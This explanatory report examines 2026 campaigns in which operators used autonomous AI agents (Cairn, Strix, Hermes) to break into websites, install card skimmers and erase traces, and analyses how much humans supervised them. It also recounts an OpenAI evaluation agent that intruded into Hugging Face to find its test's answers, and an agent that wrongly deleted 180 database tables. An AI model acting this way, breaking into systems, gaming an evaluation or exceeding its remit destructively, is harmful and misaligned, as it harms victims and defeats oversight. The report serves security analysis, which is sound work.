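# Hackers as "AI agent babysitters": people supervising autonomous attacks on websites, October 2026

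## What Fortune reported on 21 October 2026

"AI agent babysitters" is a label for hackers who have AI agents break into websites for them. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. The label comes from the American business magazine Fortune, whose senior AI reporter, Emily Forlini (2026), described one such hacker in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*. The hacker launched a large group of agents on 25 September. Over the next few weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and got into those of about 100 companies. Forlini wrote that the hacker had no more work to do after launching them.

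Relying on outside experts, she makes the broader claim that attacks of this kind are becoming more common as AI models get better at handling code and using other software. That would be a fast change. In December 2025, Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025) reported that fully autonomous attacks were still out of reach.

### The terms

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing each step based on the results of the last. Some definitions are looser, such as the one in PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026), which includes any system that works on its own to handle tasks for people. The narrower definition is more useful here because it separates agents from chatbots. An agent can act on a website directly, check the result and try something else, while a chatbot returns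 text that a person has to do something with.

To do this, a model needs a harness, the program around it that gives it tools, memory and a goal and keeps it running. When the model outputs a request to open a web page, the harness opens the page and feeds the contents back to the model, which produces the next request. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal or something stops it. The September campaign used Cairn, a free, open-source harness. In *Inside Cairn* (2026), Snorre Fagerland, the researcher at the security firm NorForge who discovered the campaign, describes Cairn as a general problem-solving engine that people can also use for penetration testing, meaning trial break-ins of the kind that companies commission against their own systems.

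The operator is the person who chooses the targets, starts the agents and pays for the models. Operators of Cairn work from a control panel, a web page where they can start agents and follow their progress. Some left their panels open to the internet without a password, which is how outsiders learned of the campaign.

Model makers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of a word. An agent that works for hours uses many tokens because the model has to read every page and error message its tools return. Forlini puts the cost of the campaign at about $5,000 in tokens, or roughly $50 for each successful breach.

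"Breach" here means unauthorised access to a site or its server, whether or not the intruder took any data. The figure of 100 companies counts breaches, and nobody has shown that they all involved data theft. Raphael Satter of the news agency Reuters, whose report also ran in Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), could not establish how far the breaches led to data theft.

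Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. A closed model is available only through its maker's service, and the maker can refuse requests and ban users. The hacker appears to have used both open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Claude Code, a harness that the American company Anthropic built for its own closed models, though Forlini lists it as a model.

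### Three degrees of human involvement

News reports use "AI-powered attack" for attacks that differ in whether a person or the software picks the target, which of them picks each step, and whether anyone can intervene.

At one end, a person carries out the attack and uses AI as a helper, asking a model to explain an error or write a piece of code, then deciding what to do with the answer. The attack stops when the person stops working. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses logs that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected from attackers' own machines. The logs show what the attackers typed into tools such as Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini. They prove that a person was giving instructions, but are weaker evidence of how closely the person was steering, because the same tools can carry out a long series of steps after a single request.

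*Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a slightly looser arrangement, in which agents did much of the work but a person still had to give approval along the way. Ransomware affiliates, who break into organisations and extort them using software that someone else supplies, used these "human-approved AI workflows" against an estimated 62 organisations.

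Supervision begins where that consent is no longer necessary. The operator names a target and a goal, and the agents choose the steps. After that, the operator can check the control panel, add advice or stop a stuck run, but doesn't have to. One person can therefore run many attacks at once, which wouldn't be possible if they had to approve each step. The word "babysitter" fits this arrangement best. The September campaign also belongs here, at least judging by the evidence that an operator set the agents their tasks.

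Some attacks have no operator in the sense used here. In July 2026 agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system was responsible but not which model was driving it. Scientific American reported that OpenAI investigated and announced that the agent was its own, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, unreleased model. OpenAI was slow to notice, according to *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Stimson, 2026). People at OpenAI had started the agents for an internal evaluation of hacking skill, but the agents went into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers, according to Cyber Magazine (2026). It took three days to discover and eject them, and Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

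In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites. Researchers attributed those incidents to a separate group of agents. Because this group had permission to use the web, it did not first have to escape from a closed test environment, as the agents in the Hugging Face case had.

The Hugging Face case showed that agents could carry out a serious intrusion without anyone ordering it. Michael Dalton, who works on infrastructure and security at OpenAI, told the audience at the 2026 Black Hat security conference to expect attackers to deliberately deploy fully automated attacks in the near future, Cyber Magazine reported. The campaign Forlini describes looks like an example of what Dalton predicted.

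### Whom the article quotes

Forlini opens with the September campaign, crediting Reuters for the story. Reuters published it on 19 October, and BNN Bloomberg ran it the same day as *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026). Forlini next draws on two academics to explain the reasons for such attacks and their economics. She then contrasts a warning about open-weight models from the head of Anthropic with the view of unnamed people who think these models help defenders more than attackers. Her example of such a defender is Hugging Face, which turned to an open-weight model after a closed one refused to help. She does not mention there that the attacking agent was OpenAI's, so a reader could easily take it for another hacker's. The next section covers an attack that same week on OpenCode, an AI coding platform.

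| Person | Post | Contribution | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Ji | Senior research analyst, Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Autonomous attacks are becoming more common, mainly because the tools have improved; open-weight models give attackers a cheaper option | Comment |
| Varun Chandrasekaran | Assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering, University of Illinois | Agents that run day and night for a fraction of a human attacker's cost change the economics of hacking | Comment |
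| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Open models pose a particular risk of widespread cyber attacks | Comment, from a published position |
| Dax Raad | Founder of OpenCode | An attacker's AI model had gone after his company's systems without pause for 48 hours | Observation, from a post on X |

Of the four, only Raad described an attack he had witnessed. Ji and Chandrasekaran are qualified to explain why agents would be useful to criminals, but neither offers a case of their own. Chandrasekaran illustrates the new economics with the $50 per breach that Forlini had already taken from Reuters, so his comment interprets that figure without adding a second measurement.

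The most important observer is Fagerland, whom Forlini does not name, referring only to "researchers". From about 2 October he found some two dozen Cairn panels that people were using maliciously, and he could watch the attacks unfold on them. NorForge withheld the victims' names, but Reuters journalists identified them by independently going through the hacker's Cairn activity. The account is therefore better supported than if only one party had examined the records, although both relied on material from a single source.

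Fagerland and Raad also had different kinds of evidence. A company under attack sees requests arriving at its servers. It may infer from their speed and persistence that a machine is sending them, but it cannot see how closely a person is supervising the machine. Hugging Face could not even identify the model. An open control panel shows the attacker's side, including the task the operator set. Fagerland's evidence about how much these hackers supervise their agents is therefore much stronger than Raad's.

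### Where "AI agent babysitters" comes from

The phrase "AI agent babysitters" appears in the article's description line, the one-sentence summary that a publisher attaches to a web page for search engines and social media: "Hackers are turning into 'AI agent babysitters' as models autonomously attack sites". The inner quotation marks suggest that Fortune was quoting somebody, but Fortune names no speaker there, and the phrase does not occur in what Ji and Chandrasekaran told Forlini about the causes and cost of the attacks. The phrase is therefore best treated as Fortune's own wording, not as an expert's term or a finding.

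The word "babysitter" also doesn't quite fit the article's first sentence, in which Forlini's hacker had nothing more to do once the agents were running. A babysitter may have a quiet evening, but is still expected to keep watch and step in if something goes wrong. The word therefore overstates the hacker's role, unless the hacker did keep watch and intervene, in which case the first sentence understates it.

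Other accounts of the same campaign give the hacker a slightly larger role. According to Reuters, the hacker did "almost none of the work" and outsourced the spree "almost entirely" to AI. In the Verge passage that a reader posted to Slashdot's *A Hacker Broke Into John Deere, SharkNinja* (2026), the agents operated "mostly" on their own. Forlini's version omits these qualifiers. The Reuters report is not wholly consistent, since one of its subheadings is "No Supervision Needed".

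Part of the disagreement may come from confusing single break-ins with the whole campaign. Fagerland told Reuters that commercially available agents could carry out a complex intrusion from start to finish without human intervention. That could be true of all of the 100 or so successful break-ins even if a person was still finding new targets, starting new runs and paying for tokens. The claim of "no additional work" is about the whole campaign, so it needs separate evidence.

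Fagerland explains that during a run, Cairn's agents post what they discover to a shared record, and a human operator can add hints to it for all of them to use. The hacker could therefore have stepped in easily, but Cairn's design does not show whether they did, or how often.

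## What the person does and what the agents do

Records from another campaign show how often the hacker stepped in. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a series of attacks, mostly on online shops, that goes back to July 2026 and was still under way at publication on 22 September. Eyal Sela, director of threat intelligence at the security firm Gambit Security, and his colleagues recovered the operator's staging server, which held the attack tools, the stolen data, the agents' logs and the instructions the operator had typed.

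The operator was after money and launched 105 attack projects between 10 and 15 September alone. The campaign compromised at least 27 companies "to varying degrees", including a Fortune 500 hospitality company, a major US airline, a large distributor of industrial supplies and an online fashion retailer. The operator obtained at least 600,000 records of unexpired payment cards from two companies. Sela writes that the software did all this "almost entirely unattended", a description that fits some stages much better than others.

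### Three harnesses

The operator used three open-source harnesses and paid for their models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models from one account.

| Harness | Function in the campaign | Model | Activity Gambit found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strix | Searches websites for weaknesses | GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai; later DeepSeek V4 Pro | 146 runs against 138 hosts (servers or site addresses), 23–31 August |
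| Cairn | Breaks in, working towards a stated objective | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 105 projects, 10–15 September |
| Hermes | Coordinates the campaign and also attacks targets directly | Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic | 260 sessions with the operator |

Strix is a penetration-testing tool that takes a website's address, probes the site and writes a report on the weaknesses it finds. Cairn takes an address and an objective, such as administrator access, and works towards it for hours until it succeeds or runs out of time, or until somebody stops it.

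Hermes has a wider range of functions. It keeps a memory from one session to the next, can search its past sessions and can start jobs on a schedule. It also uses "skills", saved instructions for particular kinds of task, which it can write and revise itself. The copy on the server had 121 skills, 78 of them for attacks. Skills reduce how much a person has to type, because the agent can look up how to do a job. The operator used Hermes as a console for the whole campaign, starting break-in jobs from it and guiding the agents once they were inside.

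### Choosing and scanning targets

The operator chose the targets. According to Antipov's account on the Russian security site SecurityLab, *ИИ-агенты взломали десятки магазинов и украли данные 600 тысяч карт* (2026), the operator preferred shops that ran their own software, judging them more promising to attack. In one case the operator gave the agent a list of 301 possible targets and told it to look only for serious weaknesses. The operator could be less selective than someone examining each shop by hand, because one instruction covered all 301 and a secure shop cost the operator only the price of a scan, which averaged about $25.

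Strix did the searching, running an average of about three scans at a time during the nine days in the table. Each completed scan produced a report, and some of these reports became the starting point for an attack by Cairn.

The operator stepped in again when there was a report to act on. In some of the prompts Sela lists, the operator tells Hermes to read a report and start, and in others asks whether the report contains anything worth pursuing. In a commissioned penetration test, a specialist would normally read the findings and decide what to do about them. This operator had the model read the report and give its opinion, but kept the decision about whether to continue. The prompts alone don't show how often the operator overruled the model, so it is unclear how much the operator was really deciding.

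### Breaking in

At this stage the agents started with an address, an objective and sometimes a report from Strix. A successful attack gave the operator some control over the victim's systems, usually within a day. Cairn could work through the whole stage by itself, and Hermes could do so with the operator checking in and suggesting what to try next.

Automated break-ins are much older than AI agents, but older tools mostly rely on scripts, which are lists of steps fixed in advance. A script tests every site for the same weakness in the same way, and when a site responds in a way the script's writer did not foresee, the script fails and moves on to the next site. An agent can change its approach. For example, if it finds a password for another system, it can try the password there, even though nobody had mentioned that system.

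Cairn worked this way, and Sela found that its routes mostly differed from victim to victim. One attack his team reconstructed started at a company's public website, got past the login protections to the administrator's pages, and continued to the server and the internal systems behind it. Antipov adds that the agent eventually reached stored card numbers and decrypted them. The weaknesses were of well-known kinds, and a script could have exploited most of them one at a time. But to script the whole route, somebody would have had to know in advance that the company had all of those weaknesses and how one led to another, which the agent worked out during the attack.

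A script needs its writer's attention before the attack and again whenever it fails. An agent needs much less attention because the model handles ordinary failures itself. A person is still useful when the agent has several possible routes and no good way to rank them, or when it has given up too early.

At this stage, most of the operator's prompts name something to test first, ask whether a particular weakness would give control of the server, or tell the agent to look deeper into one part of a site or keep to its objective. They read like the prompts of somebody who already knew how break-ins work. The agents did nearly all the work, but the person supplied some expertise, and it is unclear how well a beginner would have done with the same tools.

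### Using the access

Once inside, the agents stole card details in two ways. The simpler way was to copy details that a company had already stored, which produced the 600,000 records. Antipov reports that US banks had issued 488,372 of the cards, or 79%, and that thousands more belonged to customers in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Britain and New Zealand. Gambit passed the details to organisations that alert the affected banks.

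The other way was to install a skimmer, code hidden in a shop's payment page that copies customers' card details as they pay. A skimmer collects cards for as long as it stays in place, so the attacker needs to keep the shop from noticing or removing it. The agents hid skimmers in different places depending on what access they had gained. Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, reports that restoring a clean copy of a US wine retailer's site did not get rid of the skimmer, because a scheduled task put it back every two minutes. The task ran automatically, so neither the person nor the agent had to do anything more.

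Accounts differ on how many companies had skimmers. Sela gives five in his opening summary. Four later accounts of his findings give 19: those by Constantin and Antipov, PCWPlus' *600 ezer bankkártya adatait lophatták el AI-ügynökök segítségével* from Hungary, and Raymond (2026), in the Japanese magazine Weekly ASCII's *AIでサイバー攻撃のコスト激減 数行の指示だけで27社に侵入、カード情報60万件超が流出*. Antipov and Raymond both specify 19 of the 27 targets. Since all four writers relied on Gambit, their agreement doesn't independently confirm the figure, but it makes a misreading by one journalist very unlikely, and 19 is the better number to use. The five may be an earlier count that nobody updated, or a count of something narrower.

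PCWPlus reports that Gambit, with the help of an outside security researcher, found skimmers on more than 100 websites beyond those 19. These skimmers used the same infrastructure as the campaign, which is good evidence that the same operation was behind them. It is much weaker evidence that agents broke into the sites, since the operator could have used other methods on some of them, especially early on.

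Hermes did most of the work at this stage, but the operator also gave some of their most specific instructions here. The operator asked whether a piece of added code would attract attention, and in another prompt objected to where the agent had put code in a page. Both prompts show that the operator had looked at the agent's work. It makes sense that the operator would look more closely here than during a scan, because a failed scan costs a few dollars, whereas a clumsy skimmer could alert the shop and end the income from it.

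### Removing traces

After a theft, Hermes deleted files and other material that the attack had left on the victim's systems. The operator sometimes asked for this explicitly, saying what to remove first or what to leave alone. Antipov reports that Hermes also had a standing instruction to delete a shop's own payment data from its database after copying it. Nobody had to repeat this instruction for each victim, so a person would have had to step in to prevent the deletion.

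While processing data at a bicycle retailer, the agent created some temporary tables in the retailer's database, where each table holds one kind of information, such as orders or customers. To remove them during cleanup, it selected tables by name, but its selection was far too broad. It deleted 180 tables, including backups that the shop's administrators had made.

Nobody had to approve the deletion. A person who saw the list of 180 tables, some of them plainly the shop's own backups, would have had a good chance of catching the mistake. Light supervision let the operator attack many companies at once, but it also meant that nobody checked the list. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the operator wanted the data deleted, and the deletion was probably bad for business, since a shop that suddenly loses its data will look for the cause and may find the intruder.

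Some of the damage in the campaign was deliberate rather than an agent's mistake, at least in the sense that the agent was following a standing instruction to delete payment data. Sela calls the instructions the attacker's playbook and warns that they could disrupt a company's operations, which he says has happened in some of the breaches. It is harder to know who wrote each instruction, because Hermes can write and edit its own skills, but the operator left it running in either case.

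The bicycle retailer's loss shows that an agent with administrator access can destroy a shop's database while tidying up, even if the thief only wants card numbers. Shops might not plan for this, since such a thief has no reason to destroy the database. Backups kept inside the same database don't help, because an agent that can delete the originals can delete the copies too.

### How much the person typed

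Gambit counted 1,951 prompts that the operator typed into Hermes over 260 sessions, an average of about 7.5 per session. Sela estimated that this was only a few prompts per target. Typical prompts were short instructions in Chinese to start an attack, take a general next step or use the access an agent had gained.

The operator typed only a few prompts per target, though the attacks ran for hours. Unlike the ransomware affiliates' agents, these agents did not need to wait for a person's approval, so a Cairn project continued even if the operator typed nothing.

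Sela has records of spending or model use for about seven weeks. If the prompts cover the same period, the operator typed around 40 a day, over about five sessions. That is regular involvement in a running operation, though less than a full day's work for most people. The hacker in Forlini's Fortune article, by contrast, had nothing more to do after launching the agents.

The number of prompts per target probably also varied widely around the average. A shop that Strix scanned and found secure may have needed no prompt of its own, particularly if it was one of 301 on a list. When the agents got into a shop, the operator had more to decide: whether to go further, what to take, where to put a skimmer and what to clean up. The operator may therefore have given the worst-hit companies much more attention than "a few prompts" suggests.

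The count is a rough measure of supervision. It covers what the operator typed into Hermes, but not anything entered directly in Strix or Cairn. It also leaves out time spent reading, so an hour of watching an agent without typing counts the same as an hour away from the computer. The count is a good measure, though, of how rarely the agents needed input from the operator.

Sela's phrase "almost entirely unattended" fairly describes individual scans and many Cairn projects, but it is less accurate for the campaign as a whole. A person chose the kind of target, started the work, decided which results to follow up and checked at least some of the skimmers. Between those steps, the agents could work alone for hours.

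### How far the evidence goes

Sela bases his account on three kinds of evidence. The strongest is the stolen card records his team found on the server, along with the tools used to obtain them. The skimmers are also good evidence because they were on public websites. Gambit saw some of them there, and scanning services had recorded others before they disappeared.

The remaining evidence consists of logs and the agents' own statements about what they had achieved. These are less reliable, since a language model can report a success that did not happen. Sela acknowledges the problem but trusts the statements because his team checked substantial parts of them against the stolen data and the live skimmers, and those parts were accurate. When his team could not check a claim this way, he accepted it together with process logs, such as recorded responses from the victim's server.

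This is a reasonable method, but the claims that Gambit could check are not typical of the rest. Stolen records and working skimmers were evidence that an attack had succeeded. Minor access to a system left little evidence, and agents' claims of such access are the most likely to be exaggerated. The card thefts and the 19 skimmer cases are therefore better supported than the total of 27 companies. The doubt mainly concerns the other eight companies, or fewer if some of those eight lost stored card records.

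Somebody had also deleted 57 of the 105 September projects before Gambit could analyse them, leaving 48. Dividing the 27 companies by the 105 projects doesn't give a reliable success rate, because several projects may have targeted the same company and Hermes attacked some targets without Cairn. The reason for the deletions is also unknown. The remaining 48 projects would overstate the agents' success if the operator was clearing out failures, but understate it if the operator was hiding the most serious break-ins.

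The evidence on the division of labour is unusually direct, because the prompts were on the attacker's own server, alongside records of what the agents did in response. But the prompts don't show who typed them or whether it was always the same person. Sela writes of one operator, but two people sharing a console could leave much the same record. Gambit has not linked the campaign to any country or known group, and PCWPlus points out that prompts in Chinese are not enough to do so.

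Gambit sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the threat appearing large and new, and in his report Sela urges companies to adopt "a security stack that matches the AI speed". His statement that the agents were more patient and creative than most human attackers would be is his judgement rather than a measurement. Constantin notes that her publication, The Next Web, had not verified the findings, and the other press accounts also depend on Gambit.

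Some of Gambit's conduct makes its account more credible. It contacted many of the affected companies and worked with outside organisations, including the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that warns the owners of compromised systems. This would probably have exposed any invented victims or card numbers. Sela also calls the report interim and says that it may contain a few errors, though he expects the campaign to prove larger than he could show. Another security firm, SOCRadar, has since found these tools in criminal use. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) summarises SOCRadar's November report, which describes Strix and signs of Cairn on a different exposed server.

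## The campaign against 1,200 websites that began on 25 September

Other researchers learned from Gambit's report of 22 September which harnesses to look for. Fagerland of NorForge, which is Norwegian-led according to *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026), searched for control panels that operators had left open. He found the records of a campaign against far more companies than the operator in Gambit's report had attacked, and published his findings on 19 October. Reuters had received his report in advance and ran its own story the same day.

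### How Fagerland found the panels

Fagerland used Shodan and Censys, search engines that index internet-connected computers rather than web pages. Most of the panels he found required a login. Cairn's panels were among the most neglected, probably because operators have to add the login themselves. slabb (2026) read Cairn's source code, ran a copy, and reported in *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login* that the software ships without one.

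The first searches found only a handful of open Cairn panels, but new ones kept coming online over the next few days. Fadda (2026) writes in *Dentro Cairn* that Fagerland came across the panels by chance, but Fagerland describes a deliberate search prompted by Gambit's report.

This kind of search finds only the panels that operators left open without a password. The two dozen or so malicious panels are therefore a minimum, and the people behind them may be more careless than most operators.

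Fagerland found the first panels around 2 October, but he could still read about attacks from late September because a Cairn panel lists completed projects as well as active ones.

### What a panel showed

A Cairn panel shows each project as a graph of the agents' discoveries, dead ends and planned next steps, running from the starting point towards the goal. Anyone who opened the page could see which company the agents were attacking, their goal and their progress. The panel also shows any hints from the operator, which can indicate that a person intervened.

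One graph that Fagerland published shows an attack on a major US online retailer. In it, the agents reach the goal after planting a web shell, a hidden program that lets an intruder return to a server and control it.

The panels also contained passwords and access keys that the agents had collected from their targets. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026), NorForge counted hundreds of these secrets, and an automated checking tool classified 11% of them as valid. One operator had also written a task that gave away full control of the server where the attacker collected data.

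The victims were also at risk from any other criminal who found the same panel, who could read about a company's weaknesses, and perhaps get in with a working password, without having to attack anything first. Fagerland therefore redacted much of what he published and withheld the panels' addresses until someone could take them down. NorForge worked with Reuters to notify the affected companies, but removing the panels was up to the hosting providers, and some stayed reachable during the investigation.

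### Telling criminals from security testers

An open Cairn panel is not evidence of a crime, since some of the panels Fagerland found were empty and others appeared to be demonstrations or the work of red teams, specialists whom companies hire to attack their systems. He set those panels aside and did not name the red teams, though he pointed out that they were putting their clients at risk by leaving such records in the open. Cairn's developer, who goes by "le1xia0", wrote on X that Cairn "was not designed for hacking attacks" and that harmful use is not the intention.

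That left more than 20 panels that he judged likely to be malicious. He based this on their targets, language and instructions, which also showed that many of the panels belonged to the same actors. A list of unrelated shops in several countries, with instructions to obtain lasting access to them, does not resemble a commissioned test, which normally has a client and agreed limits. A panel with one or two projects against a single company would be harder to judge, because it could be either a crime or a careless test.

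Fagerland grouped much of the malicious activity into a handful of clusters, each made up of panels linked by their contents. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports at least three separate actors, who were after lasting access or money. The Reuters story focuses on one hacker and briefly describes two others. One had stolen a large collection of payment card data, and the other had tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

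### The campaign

The busiest cluster, which NorForge labelled AIA0001, had 14 panels and more than 1,100 projects. Its language, choice of targets and scale match those of the hacker in the Reuters story, who is also the hacker in Forlini's Fortune article.

Reuters gives a slightly higher figure of more than 1,200 sites by the end of the week before publication. The two figures are compatible because they count different things, and a project can cover more than one site. Most targets were online shops in the United States, Japan, Australia and Canada.

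The operator described the preferred methods of attack in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, or about a few sentences in English. The choice of targets took more preparation. A typical task described the targets as real shops in the four countries, with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, where an automated browser had already confirmed that customers could place orders. So a person or program had filtered out dead sites, very small shops and sites that sold nothing before the agents started.

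Fagerland concluded that the operator had automated much of the process of giving the agents tasks, and the pace of the campaign supports this. In the three weeks from 25 September, the agents took on nearly 60 new sites a day on average, while Gambit's operator, who typed instructions throughout, opened about 18 Cairn projects a day.

The agents varied their tests from shop to shop. In one case that Fagerland described to Reuters, they found no weakness in a large company's main web application. They then searched for other systems connected with the company, and found a subtle flaw in an administration page that was open to the internet. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said this was "not script kiddie stuff", referring to amateurs who run other people's tools without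 understanding them.

He was praising the agents' persistence and choice of route, and the example supports that praise. It is weaker evidence of what they achieved, because Raphael Satter, who wrote the story, said only that the agents "reported" success in this case. The same caution applies to most of the roughly 100 breaches.

### The named victims and their replies

Reuters named three large companies among the victims: farm equipment maker Deere, home appliance maker SharkNinja and engine maker Cummins. The table shows what Reuters reported about each site involved and how the company responded.

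| Company | Site | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Deere | A company website, not further identified | Had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed" |
| SharkNinja | A standalone site that held only product support information | Had contained the threat |
| Cummins | A website that an outside vendor runs for the company | Was investigating a report of a "potential cyber-attack" |

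Deere and SharkNinja each confirmed an incident, and two smaller businesses, which Reuters did not name, acknowledged breaches. Cummins said only that it was looking into a report. The other victims listed in the Cairn data did not reply. In total, four of more than 100 companies confirmed an incident.

A company's silence is not evidence against a breach, since companies have good reasons not to discuss one with a reporter, and some may not have known about it. But without their confirmation, most of the total depends on what the agents wrote in their own records. Reuters went through those records independently, which is good evidence of who the targets were. Its review does not separately confirm that each attack worked, because an agent's false report of success would look the same to a journalist as it did to Fagerland.

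Radar Digital reports that NorForge's researchers checked some cases directly and confirmed examples of compromise, including access tools found on the attacked sites. These checks and the companies' replies show that the campaign got into real systems. The figure of 100 is less certain. It could be too high if agents overreported their successes, or too low if the operator had other panels behind a password. NorForge also cautioned that different groups used different criteria for calling an operation complete, so "goal met" may not mean the same thing on every panel.

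The companies' replies suggest that the breaches were less serious than the famous names make them sound. SharkNinja said the hacker reached a site with product support information, and Cummins said its affected site was not on the company's own systems. The companies have an interest in playing down the damage, and Reuters does not report any independent check of their accounts.

It is slightly odd that a campaign aimed at working shops reached a support site. The attack on the large company's administration page suggests that agents that failed to break into a shop's main site may have moved on to less important systems at the same company. If this happened often, the operator may have gained many footholds of little value, since a support site takes no payments. Some such sites could still give access to better-protected systems, but Reuters does not report that the agents got any further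 at the three companies.

### Access and theft

Reuters could not determine how much data, if any, was copied from the victims' systems in these breaches. An intruder who controls a server can usually read the data on it without necessarily copying any, and an agent's record that it has met its goal may show only that it had access. Deere's reply applies only to its own systems and covers only what the company had found by mid-October.

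Agents had taken the passwords and keys on the panels from somewhere, so at least some information did leave the targets' systems. But NorForge's count of secrets covers more than one group's panels, so it doesn't establish how much this operator took. A stolen access key is also easier to remedy than a stolen customer database, because the company can cancel the key, but customers cannot easily change their names and addresses.

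Fagerland thinks the operator aimed to gain lasting access to shops and payment systems and make money from it later. *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also gives persistence as the apparent goal. The operator may therefore not have wanted customer data yet. The access tools that NorForge found on some sites fit this reading, because a thief who wanted to copy a database only once would have less reason to install them.

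The operator could profit from such access by adding skimmers to the shops' payment pages, as Gambit's operator did, by selling the access to other criminals, or by extorting the companies. The published records don't show which of these the operator intended, and Fagerland inferred "later monetisation" from the targets and the tasks.

If he is right, the lack of proven thefts in October is less reassuring than it seems. Reuters published its report less than four weeks after the campaign began, when an operator still collecting footholds would have stolen little data. It also matters whether each victim got the warning, because taking the operator's panels offline leaves the web shells in place, and a company won't remove a web shell it doesn't know about.

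### What is known about the operator

Fagerland and Reuters describe the operator as Chinese-speaking because the tasks on the panels were in Chinese. The simplest explanation is that the operator reads and writes Chinese, though somebody who doesn't could have copied the instructions or had a language model translate them. People in many countries write Chinese, so the language doesn't establish the operator's nationality or where they live. Fadilpašić's headline nevertheless changes "Chinese-speaking" to "Chinese hacker".

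The word "hacker" also implies a single person. Reuters describes one person, while Fagerland defines AIA0001 as a cluster of activity and calls it both a "group" and an "actor". Fourteen panels with shared contents and a preferred hosting network are good evidence of a common operation, but not that one person ran it. Fagerland's "high confidence" rating applies to his judgement that the cluster is malicious, not to who or how many people are behind it.

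It is also uncertain which models the attackers used. Fadda explains that the evidence for DeepSeek and Claude Code comes from the names of the agents' worker processes, one of which combines "claudecode" with the name of a DeepSeek model. Claude Code, or a compatible harness, was probably running a DeepSeek model, in which case Anthropic's models may not have been involved. Fagerland stressed that the names are clues and cannot confirm which model carried out any given attack.

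Fagerland found no obvious sign of state backing on any of the malicious panels, and the people running them all seemed to be after money. He added that state-sponsored hackers presumably know how to secure a dashboard. His sample could therefore have missed them, which limits what he can say about Cairn's users in general. The choice of targets is better evidence about this operator, who selected shops by traffic and checked that they took orders, and so was most likely interested in payments.

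The targets in another Cairn case suggest espionage. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes an investigation by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and gained access or took data at 10 of them. Seven of the targets were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society. Unit 42 judged with moderate confidence that this was intelligence collection linked to China.

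The two campaigns used the same language and harness, but their targets were very different. Few spies would need lasting access to hundreds of mid-sized online shops, and a human rights group would be of little use to most card thieves. The Unit 42 attackers' copy of Cairn also had a login page, which fits Fagerland's guess that such operators take more care with their dashboards, though a single case can't confirm it.

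No published evidence links the September campaign to a criminal who also works for a state or sells access to a state, but none of this rules that out.

### Whether this was the operator Gambit studied

No source links the two operators. Fagerland says Gambit's report gave him the idea for his search, but he does not say AIA0001 is the same actor. Reuters mentions Gambit's case separately, as another example of criminals using agents. It reports 25 breached companies, while Gambit reports 27.

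Both operators wrote in Chinese, attacked online shops and used Cairn. Gambit's operator ran Cairn on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter, and the worker names that Fadda lists from NorForge's panels point to the same model and service. The timing also suggests a link. Gambit published on 22 September, the new campaign started three days later, and an operator who had just lost a server to researchers might well have set up new ones.

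But these similarities are weaker evidence than they seem. Cairn is free, and anyone can pay to use the model and OpenRouter, so unconnected groups could easily end up with the same set of tools. The Unit 42 attackers had much of the same set: Cairn, instructions in Chinese and models from DeepSeek. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zeljka Zorz, 2026) describes another case, in which agents directed by Cairn broke into a medical imaging application after a day of failed attempts. As more attackers adopt Cairn, finding it on two servers becomes less useful for judging whether the same person used both.

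The operators also worked differently. Gambit's operator went straight for card data and steered the work with typed prompts, while the September operator apparently wanted access for later and relied on automated tasks across 14 panels. People change their methods, so this doesn't prove that there were two operators. Another hacker Fagerland watched, the one who stole the card data, sounds at least as much like Gambit's operator, but nobody has published evidence for that link either.

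A shared password, a shared payment account or the same stolen data on both sets of servers would be much stronger evidence of a common operator. Both firms hold records that could show such a match. Until one of them reports it, the two campaigns should count as separate cases with an unknown chance of having the same one.

### How much work was left for a person

Forlini's statement that the hacker had no more work to do after launching the agents is well supported for the individual break-ins. Successful attacks took about 23 hours on average, so 100 of them add up to about 2,300 hours in roughly three weeks. Even without counting the failures, an average of more than four attacks were in progress at any moment, so one person could not have chosen the steps in all of them.

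The panels could also have recorded any hints the hacker gave the agents. Reuters reviewed the hacker's activity and doesn't report any, but it doesn't say there were none. Fagerland told Reuters that he used to assume attacking agents would need at least some supervision, and that the technology had clearly moved past that. Even if the agents didn't need help, the hacker could still have checked the panels now and then to follow a promising target, and this wouldn't have been recorded as a hint.

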